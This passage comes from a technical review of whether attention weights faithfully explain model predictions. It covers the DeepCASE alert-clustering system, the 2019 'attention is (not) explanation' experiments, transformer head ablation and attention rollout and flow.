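The result is weaker than it appears, because a head has to be able to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a transformer computes its scores by multiplying vectors with a limited number of entries, which rules out many weight patterns. They generated 1,000 alternatives for each of a set of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and the head could have produced none of these alternatives.

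Testing random alternatives is limited, since someone might still construct one that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues believed, but not always unique. They also built a transformer with longer vectors to make the weights unique for longer texts. With scoring vectors of 64 numbers, it classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the standard design, so making the weights unique need not reduce accuracy.

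DeepCASE mostly avoids this problem because it represents alert types as one-hot vectors. These are linearly independent, so the weighted sum determines the total attention on each type exactly. The later layers can bring back some of the ambiguity. If two alert types usually come before the same events, training may give them nearly identical columns in $W$. Moving attention from one to the other would then barely change the prediction, although the clustering step would treat it as a real difference.

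### Several answers to the attention query

This ambiguity matters more for the attention query, because the query searches for weights that lead to a given output. Suppose a beaconing alert has just arrived, and the context contains a recently registered domain, a self-signed certificate and a BitTorrent alert. Suppose also that the event decoder's score for beaconing is twice the combined attention on the domain and the certificate, and that the scores for other events stay fixed. The highest score for beaconing is then 2, and the query can reach it with all the weight on the domain, all on the certificate, or any split between them, so the analyst would see whichever solution the search reached.

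Even without exact ties, the ReLU can create several separate solutions that no small adjustment improves. The search also stops after 100 steps, whether or not it has reached the best solution. The result can therefore depend on where the search starts and how large its steps are.

Whatever the result, the query can show an analyst that some of the earlier alerts are compatible with what happened, but it can't show that the network relied on them.

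DeepCASE uses the adjusted totals to find a matching cluster, so they still accurately describe the input to that step. Whether the explanation is faithful therefore depends partly on whether the analyst reads it as explaining the network's prediction or the match with a cluster.

### Contexts with nothing relevant

Attention weights add up to 1, so the display distributes 100% of the attention among the earlier alerts even if none of them has anything to do with the new one. If there are three earlier alerts and each has a score of 5, each receives a weight of one third. The weights are the same if all three scores are −5, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

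Placeholders can receive some of this attention, as in the benign cluster where "no context" received 47.95%. But a machine with ten or more alerts in the past day has no placeholders, so the attention must go to real alerts, even if all ten are irrelevant. Two equally uninformative contexts can therefore look very different to an analyst. The experts who worked with Teuwen and colleagues also had the most difficulty with contexts that had no relevant alerts.

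Very small differences between weights are hard to interpret too. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) studied attention weights using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention, grouped states of the same rank across all the texts, and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's outputs. If attention identifies the informative hidden states, groups with more attention should also have more mutual information.

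They tested this on 11 datasets for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They measured the match with a weighted Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order. It averaged 0.80 for additive attention, the type that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, and 0.45 for the dot-product type that transformers use. Additive attention with a recurrent network that reads in both directions reached 0.92.

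They also fixed the attention weights in this last design and trained the rest of the network around them. The correlation fell on all 11 datasets, but it did not fall when they instead fixed the hidden states and trained only the attention mechanism from scratch. This suggests that additive attention learns to find informative hidden states.

Wen and colleagues' analysis is probably the best formal evidence in favour of attention, but it supports only a limited claim. The estimates describe groups of hidden states across a whole dataset, so they cannot confirm the explanation of a single decision. A hidden state can also contain information that the output layer does not use. They acknowledge that their analysis covers the hidden states but not the words themselves. DeepCASE also computes its attention scores differently from all three mechanisms they tested.

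They found that the match was worse when the attention weights were close together. When they replaced the softmax with a version that tends to produce more uneven weights, the correlation improved or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. In DeepCASE's ten-alert example, the seven alerts other than beaconing have weights between 0.0043 and 0.0050, so it would be unwise to conclude from those weights that BitTorrent was more relevant than BitCoinMiner.

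### A risk label from a different source

The network learned to predict the next alert, while analysts judge the risk. An alert can matter a lot for one task and be useless for the other.

Suppose an alert about disabled antivirus software appears equally often before every type of alert, whatever else is in the context. It does not help predict the next alert, so training does not push the network to attend to it. An analyst might still consider it the clearest sign of an attack. If the network gives it almost no attention, contexts with and without it can end up in the same cluster.

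As Teuwen and colleagues point out, DeepCASE therefore assumes that contexts with similar totals have similar relevant alerts, and so probably deserve the same label. The equations do not guarantee this, and nothing corrects the network when the assumption is wrong.

Van Ede and colleagues repeated the clustering with equal weight on every position in the context, which indicates how much the labels depend on attention. This version automatically labelled 80.59% of the later alerts with 91.25% accuracy, compared with 86.72% and 91.47% with attention. Attention helped DeepCASE match more alerts to known clusters, but knowing which alerts were in the context was enough to label most alerts about as accurately. Harmless alerts dominate these figures, so the comparison could hide a larger difference for attacks.

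### How different two neighbours can be

The clustering threshold limits how well one explanation can represent a whole cluster. The L1 distance counts shifted attention twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added, so the share of attention on different types is half the distance, or 5% at the original threshold of 0.1.

Teuwen and colleagues tuned DeepCASE separately for each of their four datasets and arrived at much higher thresholds. One contained all the alerts, and the other three left out alerts from noisy detection rules to different degrees.

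| Dataset | Maximum distance | Attention on different types | Fewest steps between contexts with nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Ede and colleagues | 0.1 | 5% | 20 |
| Teuwen and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.8 | 40% | 3 |
| Lightly filtered | 0.75 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Moderately filtered | 0.9 | 45% | 3 |
| Heavily filtered | 1.0 | 50% | 2 |

The last column matters because DBSCAN can connect distant contexts through a chain of neighbours. Two contexts with no attention on any shared type have a distance of 2, the largest possible. With a threshold of 0.1, connecting them takes at least 20 steps. With a threshold of 1.0, a single intermediate context can connect them if it has enough neighbours. For example, a context with all its attention on a recently registered domain and one with all its attention on a gaming client could end up in the same cluster through a third context with half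 its attention on each.

These are upper limits, and most neighbours may be much closer together. Teuwen and colleagues also had good reason to choose the looser settings, because they wanted the most accurate labels. On the heavily filtered data, their tuned settings raised the macro F1-score from 0.447 to 0.854. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the rare "Incident" class the same weight as the common "Non-Incident" class. They changed several settings at once, so the distance threshold may account for only part of the gain.

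Another of these settings, the minimum confidence, weakens the link between attention and prediction. Tuning set it to 0.05, the lowest value available, on all four datasets. DeepCASE could therefore use an attention vector even if the network gave the alert that actually occurred a probability of only 5%, whereas the original settings required at least 20%.

An analyst could notice the effect of the looser distance in a single explanation. Suppose analysts have labelled a context "Incident", and it has half its attention on beaconing and half on a recently registered domain. A new context has half its attention on beaconing and half on a gaming client, and no other labelled context is near it. The distance between the two is exactly 1.0, so with the loosest setting DeepCASE would also label the new alert "Incident". The display would then show half the attention on the gaming client, which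 played no part in the analysts' decision.

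## Experiments that change the attention of recurrent models

The equations show how attention weights could mislead an analyst, but only experiments on trained networks can show how often they do. Four groups of researchers published such experiments in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks that process text. They changed the attention weights, or fixed them before training, and measured the effect on the output. The groups agree on many of the measurements but disagree about what the results prove.

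### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions. Their main network was a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions, with attention over the hidden states. For comparison, they trained an averaging network, in which the vector for each word depends on that word alone.

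For every text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient importance, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. Jain and Wallace repeated the comparison with leave-one-out importance. The table gives the mean τ for some tasks, with a range where it differed between classes.

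| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Artificial questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

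Across all tasks, the mean correlation between the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups to 0.47 on notes where the network found no diabetes. For the averaging network, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because its hidden states mix information from the whole text, while a display shows each weight beside a single word.

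The averaging network's high values result partly from how the gradient is calculated. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so each word's gradient in that network is its own weight multiplied by another number. But leave-one-out importance does not hold the weights fixed, and the averaging network's attention weights also correlated more strongly with that measure than the BiLSTM's did, by about 0.375 on average.

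Kendall's τ could make attention look worse than it is. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their order in either ranking is close to random, which pulls τ towards zero even if both rankings have the same words at the top. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, yet those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. They concede that attention might still be reliable for the top few words. This concession is important because those are the words most people look at in a heat map.

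### Different weights with the same prediction

To test their other expectation, Jain and Wallace kept a trained BiLSTM's hidden states unchanged and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review in which "waste" had a large weight, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every dataset, they found texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly affected the prediction.

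They then searched deliberately for misleading weights. For each text, an optimisation algorithm looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln\frac{\beta_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j + \beta_j}{2}$$

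The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. In the earlier example of a certificate, a packed executable and beaconing, the two sets of weights have a divergence of only 0.06. The search often reached a divergence close to 0.69, which means it had moved nearly all the attention to other words. In the film review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

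The main exception was when the BiLSTM predicted that a patient had diabetes. In those cases, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives that were fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the attention moves to other words.

Shuffling the attention weights can also have little effect on the output because the hidden states are similar. If the vector at every position were the same, any set of attention weights would give the same weighted sum. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) compared an ordinary LSTM with two versions designed to keep the hidden states more distinct. Shuffling the weights changed the outputs of the modified networks significantly, so the weak effect in ordinary LSTMs seems to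 come partly from their similar hidden states.

### Removing the items with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output. This test is easier to pass than one that ranks words, because the mixing of words inside the hidden states doesn't count against attention. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. For example, if a context had weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, removing the first hidden state, the one for "beaconing", would leave weights of 0.26 and 0.74.

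Their main network attends to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. They removed the sentence with the most attention, and separately a different sentence chosen at random, and counted how often each removal changed the predicted class:

| Dataset | Only the top sentence changed it | Only the random sentence changed it | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
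| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The sentence with the most attention usually matters more than a random one, but in at least 84% of cases, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. They still found the result surprising, because these networks typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

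Removing several hidden states in turn avoids the problem of repetition. Serrano and Smith removed them in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. They then repeated the test with the states ordered by a gradient, which measured how fast the probability of the predicted class rose with each attention weight. If a ranking is good, removing the first few states should change the decision. In 10 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

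The networks without a sentence level attend directly to the words, often hundreds of them. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often changed only after a large share of the words were removed. It changed much earlier with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and earlier still with no encoder. In the networks without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

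This agrees with the result for averaging networks, although Serrano and Smith used different data and a different test. But the networks with better explanations were less accurate. Compared with a recurrent encoder, having no encoder lowered the word-level networks' accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points, and combining each word only with its close neighbours lowered it by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

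Researchers still use this removal test. *CVTA* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts irregular time series, removing either the three most attended or the three least attended variables. Removing the least attended ones had almost no effect on the error, which the paper presents as evidence that the weights are faithful. This half of the test is too easy to pass, because a variable with a tiny weight contributes little to the weighted sum. Removing it at the attention layer will rarely change much, even if the variable strongly affected the other weights.

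### Weights that no trained network produced

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the weak correlations but rejects the conclusions drawn from shuffled and adversarial weights. The network learned its attention mechanism together with its other layers, but the search for adversarial weights bypassed that mechanism and chose new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained network could produce such weights across a whole dataset.

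They also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. In these tasks, the network reduces a text to a single number, and the average film review in the data has 179 words. With 179 weights to adjust, a search can unsurprisingly find another combination that gives the same result.

Jain and Wallace had acknowledged part of this, writing that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention mechanism and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Their argument is strongest against a display that presents one word as the only reason for a prediction.

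Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, a uniform-attention baseline, they fixed equal attention weights on all positions and trained the rest of the BiLSTM as usual. If this network does as well as the original, the task does not require learned attention. They compared the networks' F1-scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the network finds.

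| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their other tests. This somewhat weakens the original criticism, because 20 Newsgroups had also produced the lowest correlation between attention and gradients, while Diabetes, where attention helped most, had produced the highest. The pattern isn't strict, since attention helped least on AG News but the correlations there, 0.35 to 0.42, were typical.

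Another test measured how much attention varies by chance, using eight networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values before training. On SST, the networks attended to similar words. When they found no diabetes in a hospital note, their weights differed a lot between networks. A large divergence in such cases is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. It also makes it hard to read those weights as reasons, because a doctor could get quite different explanations for the same negative result from two equally good networks.

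### An adversary that is a real network

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried to meet their own objection by training a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscript $a$ refers to the adversary and $b$ to the original network. TVD is the difference between the two networks' class probabilities, calculated as for leave-one-out importance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for attention weights that differ from the original network's.

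On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4 and about the same F1-score as the original model. One adversary for film reviews reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1-score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. Attention was again harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered the F1-score from 0.775 to 0.690.

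Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that searching for separate weights for each text had exaggerated the problem, and their plots of divergence against prediction error support this. But their experiment also confirms the central worry for some tasks, since two trained networks can make nearly the same predictions about film reviews while placing most of their attention on different words.

This proves that good predictions are not a reason to trust the accompanying weights. It still doesn't prove that either network's explanation is wrong, because each set of weights could accurately describe its own network, just as two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different symptoms.

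### Learned weights in a simpler network

The fourth test by Wiegreffe and Pinter gives the best evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. They took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. This network could learn how to interpret each word, but the weights for each text were fixed in advance. They compared four sources of weights by F1-score:

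| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were mostly much less useful, although the adversary itself made good predictions with them. For film reviews, the simple network scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's.

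The Anemia dataset is an exception, with almost identical scores for the original and adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its examples are positive and that a few words in them indicate the label, which makes it hard for an adversarial model to place its attention on other words. The adversarial weights also stayed closer to the original weights on Anemia than on the other datasets.

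The test measures whether the weights point to useful words for the task, not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words, so the weights can be informative about the task and still be an unfaithful explanation of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the result as a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

Besides the importance of words, the weights may also give the simple network a strong hint about the answer, even though that network processes each word separately. The BiLSTM computed the weights after processing the whole text, so it could have identified a review as positive and then put most of its attention on the positive words.

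### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues thought that the conflicting results came from the choice of tasks. They repeated the uniform-attention test on single-text classification, translation, and tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

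They also distinguished between training a network with equal attention weights and imposing equal weights on an already trained network. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. For translation, it shows the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations.

| Task | Score with attention | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights imposed after training |
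|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Premise and hypothesis (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

On the film reviews, a network can learn to do almost as well without attention, so the task doesn't need it. But a network trained with attention loses 6.3 points when its attention weights are removed, so that network does use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-attention baseline tests only whether the task needs attention.

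Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks by treating attention over a single text as a gate, a component that strengthens or weakens parts of a signal. They consider attention a real explanation when the weights also depend on a second input, such as a question.

The large accuracy losses on pairs of sentences are less informative than they look. In the design that Vashishth and colleagues tested, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the classifier receives no information about the hypothesis, and its accuracy falls to about 34%, roughly the same as guessing among three answers. The weights therefore carry essential information, but they can still be a poor guide to which word mattered.

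The correlations that Jain and Wallace measured also count against the claim that attention explains tasks with two texts. Question answering depends heavily on attention, yet its attention weights correlated less with gradients and leave-one-out importance than those in most of the single-text tasks.

Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction in 200 film reviews and 200 artificial questions from bAbI. Half of the examples had shuffled weights. With the original weights, the annotators found the words relevant in 84% of the reviews and 98.5% of the questions. Shuffling lowered the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84% on the reviews, but from 98% to 24% on the questions.

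In the film reviews, people approved of the highlighted words, but the network could usually reach the right answer without putting the weight on those words. This clearly shows that raters can agree with an explanation that isn't faithful to the model, although these raters weren't specialists. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) also compares attention with human annotations, using pairs of sentences.

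### Which results apply to DeepCASE

Like the averaging network, DeepCASE applies its attention weights to unmixed vectors, which in DeepCASE are one-hot. But it computes the weights from the whole context, as the BiLSTM does, whereas the averaging network computes each word's raw score from that word alone (and the question, if there is one). The high correlations for averaging networks are therefore encouraging, but they are not enough to predict what the same test would find in DeepCASE.

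The one-hot vectors remove one cause of the BiLSTM's poor results. Vectors for different types of alert never resemble each other, so moving attention between types always changes the weighted sum. In the ten-alert example from van Ede and colleagues, three beaconing alerts hold 97% of the attention. If we shuffled the ten weights, the three large ones would land on the three beaconing positions once in 120 shuffles on average. Every other shuffle would move the totals by a distance of at least 0.5, five times the limit for a match.

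DeepCASE would therefore do well on a shuffling test that measured only the totals. The same test on the final labels could give a different result, because the shuffled context might match another cluster with the same label, or match none and go to an analyst.

Under Vashishth and colleagues' classification, DeepCASE's network is a single-sequence model, because the alert being judged does not affect the original attention weights and is used only in the attention query.

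The query closely resembles the adversarial search of Jain and Wallace. Both keep the output layer fixed, adjust the attention weights for one sequence at a time with the same optimisation method, and bypass the part of the network that normally computes attention. The adversarial search is for weights that keep the prediction the same, whereas the query is for weights that improve it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection therefore applies to DeepCASE too. They defend attention on the grounds that a trained mechanism produced the weights. An analyst who reads weights from the attention query can't use that defence, because the query replaced the weights that the mechanism produced.

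Attention may also vary by chance between networks. Van Ede and colleagues report average performance over ten runs, but not whether those runs gave similar attention to the same context. If the attention differed, analysts could see a different explanation after each retraining, even if the labels were equally good.

### DeepCASE with equal weights

Van Ede and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, in which they clustered with equal weights. They removed the Context Builder, so each of the ten positions had a weight of 0.1, and tested this on the Lastline alerts and on HDFS, a dataset of server logs.

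| Measure | With attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lastline, first month: reduction in sequences to inspect | 93.64% | 95.69% |
| Lastline, later months: alerts labelled automatically | 86.72% | 80.59% |
| HDFS, training data: reduction in sequences to inspect | 92.26% | 94.32% |
| HDFS, test data: entries matched automatically | 96.43% | 98.82% |

Attention did better in only one of the four comparisons, although that one matters most for daily use. Van Ede and colleagues present the gain as larger than their table shows. They compare the 80.59% for equal weights with DeepCASE's overall workload reduction of 90.53%, and conclude that attention roughly halves the analysts' remaining work. But the 90.53% includes a further step in which analysts label new clusters among the unmatched alerts, and the 80.59% does not. In the automatic step alone, attention cuts the share of unmatched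 alerts from 19.41% to 13.28%, or by about a third.

The equal-weights version was also at a disadvantage because Van Ede and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments, including a maximum distance of 0.1 between neighbours. With equal weights, replacing one alert with another of a different type lowers one type's total by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.1, which gives a distance of 0.2, so two contexts could match only if they had the same number of alerts of each type.

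Attention allows more changes in the context. In the ten-alert example, all seven alerts other than beaconing could change type, and if the weights stayed the same, the context would remain within the limit. Some of the gain on later Lastline alerts may come from this tolerance, and a looser limit might have given the equal-weights version a similar benefit, but the published comparison doesn't show whether either is true.

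In the first month, equal weights produced about 4,540 clusters, compared with 1,642 with attention. Equal weights also left about 41,000 sequences with too few neighbours to form a cluster, while attention left only 4,800. Attention still left more sequences unclustered overall, because DeepCASE also set aside 106,100 sequences in which the network had too little confidence. The equal-weights version presumably lacked this check because the network had been removed.

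The experiment also differs from the uniform-attention baseline for text, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network with equal attention weights and measured its predictions. Van Ede and colleagues had no network left to train, so their comparison cannot show whether attention helps to predict the next alert. They did compare DeepCASE's predictions with those of two earlier systems. On the Lastline data, DeepCASE predicted 98.06% of cases correctly, Tiresias 96.21% and DeepLog 90.40%, but those systems differ from DeepCASE in other ways besides their use of attention.

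Even if attention improved clustering in a fair and convincing test, that would not show that its explanations are correct. A method can match more contexts by ignoring more of what they contain. Suppose DeepCASE always put all its attention on the most recent alert. Each type of alert under judgement would have at most 292 possible contexts, one for each of the 291 alert types and one for the placeholder. Almost every new alert would find a match, and since most alerts are harmless, most of the labels would probably be right. But the display would always show the most recent alert as the whole reason, even for attacks that began with a suspicious download several alerts earlier.

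## Experiments on transformers and on replacements for raw attention

DeepCASE's network produces ten attention weights per context. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which makes about 2.1 million weights for a text of 122 tokens. Software that shows users one number per word must combine these weights, and researchers have proposed many ways to do so. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support combining attention with gradients, but the tests they used have serious faults.

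### Why attention is harder to read in a transformer

A transformer layer computes a weighted sum for every position and adds it to that position's existing vector. This addition, the residual connection, lets information pass through a layer without appearing in the attention weights. The vectors in the sum also have different lengths, so a large weight on a short vector may add very little. The mixing between positions that starts after the first layer is a further problem.

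Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the model spread its attention almost evenly over the words.

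### Removing single heads

One way to deal with the large number of heads is to find out which ones matter, and Kadem and Zheng review experiments that do this by intervening on the model. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a dataset, because later layers may never have received a zero during training and could fail for that reason alone.

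Researchers can remove many heads, including some with readable attention patterns, one at a time with little loss in performance. But a small loss doesn't prove that a head did nothing, because another head may perform the same function. Some heads become active only when others are missing, and some suppress an answer that the rest of the network would have given.

Intervention can also change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment by Basile and colleagues, who suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language and reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%. This is good evidence that those heads affect the output, but it is little evidence of which words in a given input led to a given output, which is what a user reading a heat map wants to know.

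### Attention that predicts behaviour on new inputs

Attention might be informative about a model even where it explains single decisions poorly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject sequences of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

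A model that only counts brackets will accept the sequence `())(` because it has two of each kind. A model that checks nesting will reject it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, but they differed widely on 1,000 new sequences of this kind.

Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from attention on familiar sequences alone. They looked for heads that consistently gave either more or less attention to brackets at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones than to all other brackets. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new sequences, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new sequences had such a head.

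They also tested the prediction on models they had held back. Given one model that follows the nesting rule and one that doesn't, the presence of such a head ranked the pair correctly about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking by training settings alone, such as the number of layers, was correct 95% of the time. But when they held back every model with a given combination of settings, accuracy fell to 54% using the settings, which is close to chance, and to 73% using the heads.

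Li and colleagues then made all the attention weights equal. Models with heads that always favoured the brackets where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones became worse at rejecting the new sequences, while models with heads that switched between the two groups depending on how the sequence ended became better at it. The switching heads indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, but they made the model worse at applying it.

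On familiar sequences, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those would have suggested that attention hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned statements into questions, a different attention pattern again predicted how the models treated new sentences, but removing the heads that produced it had almost no effect.

Attention could therefore help engineers guess how a classifier will behave when its data changes, but this doesn't justify telling an analyst that a particular alert led to a particular label. Security teams would also find the method hard to copy, because they don't have hundreds of trained models to compare or a short list of rules that those models might have learned.

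### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. For attention rollout, they average the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

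Each row of $R$ shows how much of every input reaches one position in the last layer $L$.

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads three alerts: a recently registered domain, a suspicious download and beaconing. In the first layer, the download position puts 0.8 of its attention on the domain and 0.2 on itself, and the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the beaconing position puts 0.8 on the download and 0.2 on itself. The classifier reads only the beaconing position. With the residual connection included, the first layer becomes

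$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the beaconing row of the second layer becomes $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$. Multiplying this row by $A^{(1)}$ gives $(0.16, 0.24, 0.60)$.

| Alert | Attention in last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently registered domain | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Suspicious download | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Beaconing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

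The last layer ignores the domain, but rollout reveals that information about it arrives through the download position.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass between the final position and each input. The route to the domain has two pipes of capacity 0.4, so its flow is 0.4. The flows in the table add up to more than 1 because each is calculated separately. Attention flow is also slow for long texts. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

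In their verb experiment, the correlation with the word-replacement test rose from 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69. Rollout and flow helped much less with a pretrained model that judged film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

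Rollout also assumes that the residual connection and the attention output contribute equally. This is a convenient guess, because either vector may be longer than the other. If we left the residual connection out of the example, the domain would receive 0.64 instead of 0.16. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) adds that rollout gives all heads equal importance and leaves out both the nonlinear steps and the final classifier. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but treats the result as describing how information moves through the attention layers, not exactly what happens to the hidden states.

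### Including the size of the vectors

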